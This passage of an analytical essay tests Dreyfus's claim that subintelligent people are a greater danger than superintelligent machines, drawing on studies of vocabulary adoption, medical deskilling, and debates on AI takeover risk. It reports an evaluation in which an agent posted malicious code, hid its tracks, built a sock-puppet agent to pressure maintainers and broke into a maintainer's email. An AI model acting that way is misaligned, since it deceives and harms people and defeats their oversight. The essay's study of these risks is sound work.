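Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence about causes. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

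People evidently pick up a machine's habits, mostly without realizing it. But the effect was about as large as the one researchers find between two people in conversation, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't involve any loss of judgement. The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the expected level in several kinds of podcast, after people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing. If speakers were avoiding it for that reason, they were showing good social judgement. OpenAI had also made later models use the word less, so avoidance may be only part of the explanation.

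Writing is harder to interpret, because people can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, were written or edited with a language model. This estimate measures how much people use the tool. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human revisions of essays with revisions by three language models. The models' versions differed greatly from both the original drafts and the human revisions. A writer who accepts such changes will publish machine-like prose, even if he could have written something different himself.

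### Endoscopists without the software

People may also lose a skill by leaving it to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centers introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review treats this as an early signal. The study was not randomized and the periods were short, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain the drop.

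A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. That last figure overstates their improvement, because three doctors with low rates did few examinations in the final phase. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it,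 but their performance was neither better nor worse afterward.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, which lies outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Slight evidence suggests that AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of only six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

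Even a well-established loss of skill would fit Dreyfus's warning only in part. A doctor who searches the screen less carefully because the software is searching it loses the skill through disuse, without having to think of herself as a machine or follow more rules than before. But she would lose a practised eye, the kind of ability the brothers put at the top of their scale.

### Resembling a machine that learns

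In 1972, becoming like a machine meant following rules. Someone who modeled himself on a neural network would instead think that he had absorbed an enormous number of cases and responded to each new one by its likeness to them. The brothers describe experts similarly, citing an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. By their standards, this self-image would be more accurate than the one Dreyfus warned against. Jordan's change of mind suggests that people might also find it easier to accept.

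The Dreyfus brothers' expert gained his skill by caring how things turned out, and in chapter 9 Dreyfus says that a person's concerns determine what he notices. Someone who modeled himself on a chatbot might have a fluent answer for every situation and nothing at stake in any of them. One could call him subintelligent because he had lost his concern, but he might still have flexible judgement. Dreyfus thought that people who lost their concern would lose that judgement too. Chatbots make this doubtful, since they cope with a great variety of new situations without a human body or human needs. If flexibility does not depend on caring, a person who grew more like today's machines could stop caring, which would be a great loss, and still be intelligent.

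## Does the sentence answer warnings about superintelligent AI?

Dreyfus's sentence would be a convenient reply to people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but it does not seem to have become a standard line in that debate. Web searches for its wording turned up no dated text that uses it in an argument about AI risk. The searches did not cover news archives or research preprints, so such texts may exist. Some philosophers have revived Dreyfus's argument about machines without quoting his warning about people, and other writers have drawn a contrast much like his without mentioning him.

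### Fjelland's revival of the argument

The fullest revival comes from Ragnar Fjelland of the University of Bergen, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He grants that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, but he thinks this works only in closed, idealized worlds such as a board game. Real understanding, he says, requires growing up, belonging to a culture and acting on things. To find out whether one thing causes another, someone has to change the first and watch the second, as John Snow did in London around 1850 when he sealed a water pump he suspected of spreading cholera. Fjelland argues that computers cannot do this because they are "not in the world". As evidence, he describes a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, which called his question about shaking hands dumb but could not explain why.

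This evidence is badly out of date. Current language models can explain what is odd about such a question. AI agents also write programs, run them and revise them based on the results, so they can intervene without a body.

Fjelland is more persuasive about people. He thinks that those who overrate technology tend to underrate human beings, and his example is the enthusiasm for Big Data, the search for correlations in huge data sets. Some of its advocates argued that science could largely do without causes. Fjelland takes their implicit message to be that computers need not learn to think like people, because people can learn to think like computers. He mentions a Google model that estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. In 2013 it reported twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official US figures, probably because it was partly detecting winter rather than flu.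 This is close to what Dreyfus feared on page 192, since people were adopting a machine's way of reasoning because its results impressed them. But researchers caught the error by checking the model against the official figures, so older habits of reasoning had survived.

In a later article, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) discusses a book by the mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who argue that machines will never rule the world. They hold that engineers can reproduce a system only with a complete mathematical model of it, and that nobody can make such a model of anything as complex as a brain. Fjelland accepts the argument. However, language models already converse fluently, though nobody has a complete model of conversation.

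Fjelland does not accept the reassurance that Landgrebe and Smith draw from it. He doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, and says he cannot exclude rule by idiots. He also describes a "degeneration effect", the decay of skills that people stop practising. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its GPS antenna came out of position, and it drifted off course for thirty hours. The officer on duty failed to see an important buoy but did not report this because he trusted the equipment, and the ship ran onto a sandbar. Fjelland agrees with Dreyfus both that computers will not match people and that people may decline. These two beliefs are independent, since the officer's lapse would have been just as serious if computers were going to become superintelligent thirty years later.

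The AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, uses Dreyfus's first-step fallacy to dismiss the idea that AI will surpass humanity. He fears "artificial stupidity" instead. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost more than $23 million, and Bishop worries that armed robots could escalate a border incident in the same way. Dreyfus's sentence excludes this danger, which comes from machines that are less intelligent than people but control something important.

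### Similar warnings that do not mention Dreyfus

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the prospect of AI surpassing its creators and taking over to an urban legend. He thought alarm about it distracted people from the danger of handing authority to "basically clueless machines", a disaster that needed no further breakthroughs. Each step toward it makes sense at the time. People have good reason not to do large sums on paper, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic system risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw no harm in relying on machines as long as people did not credit them with understanding and kept up their own skills. Otherwise people would trust the machines with tasks the machines could not handle, and would be helpless if the machines shut down.

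Dennett repeated the warning in a later book. Maden (2024) recounts in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* that Dennett proposed legally requiring advertisers to list the known shortcomings of their software, much as medical companies must list side effects. His contrast between the supposed danger and the real one has almost the same form as Dreyfus's. But Dennett believed that superintelligence was possible in principle, though far harder to build than its enthusiasts claimed. The people he describes lose their abilities through disuse and misplaced trust, not through their self-image.

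The futurist Roger Spitz (2026) comes closer to Dreyfus's wording. In an essay on human resilience, he suggests that the existential risk may lie in people who "start thinking and responding like idle machines", a condition he associates with "superstupidity". He draws on Heidegger, Kierkegaard and Sartre, all of whom Dreyfus had also used, which may explain the resemblance. Spitz is more careful than Dreyfus in asking whether superstupidity could be *as* dangerous as superintelligence, which leaves open that both are dangerous.

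A person can reject the label "superhuman" for AI and still worry about what the machines may do. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word because today's AI systems lack consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. She argues that people who call these systems superhuman for solving problems faster lose sight of most of what matters about being human, which is very like Dreyfus's complaint about the computer paradigm. But when she put this objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023, she did not dispute his practical concerns. She agrees with him that it is dangerous to build powerful, unpredictable AI into defense systems and critical infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control it better.

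### What Christiano and Hinton fear

Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts, and began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things on Earth as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

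This definition concerns what the systems do, so they could meet it without a body, consciousness or the kind of situation in which Dreyfus thought people live. It does mention goals, and Dreyfus denied that a list of objectives could stand in for human needs. Bishop similarly asks why a robot that cannot form its own goals would try to subjugate anyone, unless an engineer had programmed it to. But a system may not need goals of its own to meet the definition. Spitz points out that a heat-seeking missile has a goal, and nobody supposes that it cares about hitting the target.

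Christiano gave a more worrying example, which Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge it had been given. When people got in the way, the agent covered its tracks. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the email of the person who maintained the code. A single incident cannot support a figure like 10%, which is Christiano's personal judgement, but it does show that a system pursuing an assigned task can work against people without any prior wish to dominate them.

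Dreyfus's philosophy contains a more serious reply to the warnings than the point that machines have no feelings. Hinton said at the lectures that the central difficulty is that "being intelligent" and "wanting what we want" are very different things. Dreyfus thought they were closely connected, because he held that flexible intelligence depends on human concerns. If he was right, a machine that could outwit people in every kind of situation would need concerns much like theirs, and Hinton's brilliant but alien system could not exist. However, the flexibility of chatbots counts against this reply. A defender could still say that the abilities required for a takeover are the ones that depend on human needs, but would have to explain which abilities these are and why they depend on those needs.

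### One danger or two

Without Dreyfus's argument about computers, his sentence does not rule out that people are losing their judgement while machines are becoming dangerous.

Perhaps Dreyfus only meant that subintelligent people were the greater danger. But ranking two dangers requires considering how likely each is and how bad it would be. Dreyfus could skip this because he thought superintelligent machines were not coming. Someone who thinks Christiano's estimate is ten times too high still accepts a 1% chance that people will permanently lose control within a year. It is far from obvious that a slow and possibly reversible loss of skill is a greater danger, even if it is much more likely.

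Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss many arguments of this type under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority". They reply that AI safety is not an "either-or issue", and that work on safe machines may help with the other problems too. Their survey sets out to classify the skeptics' mistakes, so it is not neutral, and they are too quick to call the competition for attention illusory. Legislators and research funders do have to choose between problems, which can be a reason to spend less on a danger but doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

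The two dangers may also make each other worse. Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system, and compared this to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The gap that makes this difficult grows if the machines improve or the supervisors deteriorate. In the GitHub case, the agent invented a user to put social pressure on the code's maintainers. A maintainer going through a checklist might note that a second person supported the request and approve it, while an experienced one might feel that this stranger was oddly eager and look again. Dreyfus feared that people would lose this kind of judgement. If programmers come to rely on AI to review code, as the officer on the *Royal Majesty* relied on GPS, fewer of them may develop it.

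The likely size of this effect is uncertain, because studies of deskilling among endoscopists have had mixed results. Excellent human judgement would also not be enough by itself to control a superintelligent AI, just as a bright five-year-old is not much better placed than a dull one to supervise a tough adult.

### The case for Dreyfus's warning

The best argument for Dreyfus's sentence is that the harm he named requires no advance in AI. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* got into trouble with nothing more advanced than a navigation receiver. Someone who believes that Christiano is wrong about everything therefore still has a reason to worry now about what people are becoming.

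Talk of superintelligence can also draw attention away from this harm. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms "misdirect public concern", whether people use them to promote AI or to warn against it. A government that sees AI as a race to build a superintelligent machine has little reason to ask how existing machines affect their users. Dennett made a similar complaint, but offered no evidence that fear of a takeover crowds out other concerns. That fear might instead make people more reluctant to let a chatbot make their decisions.

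Some skeptics still defend the first half of Dreyfus's sentence as well. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written around September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether it is possible. He thinks that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He also dismisses the hope, which he traces to the 1960s, that models will program ever better versions of themselves. Minsky's "spiral of acceleration", which Dreyfus quoted, is a version of that hope. But Newport does not say which innovations are missing, and he wrote before the AI-written proofs of November. Those proofs make it harder to be confident that superintelligence is many breakthroughs away, though they do not show that it is near.

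Newport blames OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence for that summer's attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it removed restrictions from its agents and ran them in poorly contained conditions. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not the end of humanity. Like Dreyfus, he thinks an exaggerated idea of what machines can become may do damage even if they never live up to it. Newport attributes that damage to reckless engineers, while Dreyfus was concerned about everyone who accepted the idea.

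Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between the two halves of Dreyfus's sentence. They think AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them. They criticize many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest opponents, for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Christiano could reply that a system in control of events would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

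Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, which is roughly the line Dreyfus drew between the formal and nonformal areas of his table. But they do not claim that the gap is permanent, and they plan to repeat the tests as the models improve.

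They recommend a broad range of defenses, including making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and building society's ability to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defense. Keeping people capable of judging for themselves would fit well into such a plan. Dreyfus saw no need for the accompanying work on superintelligent machines.
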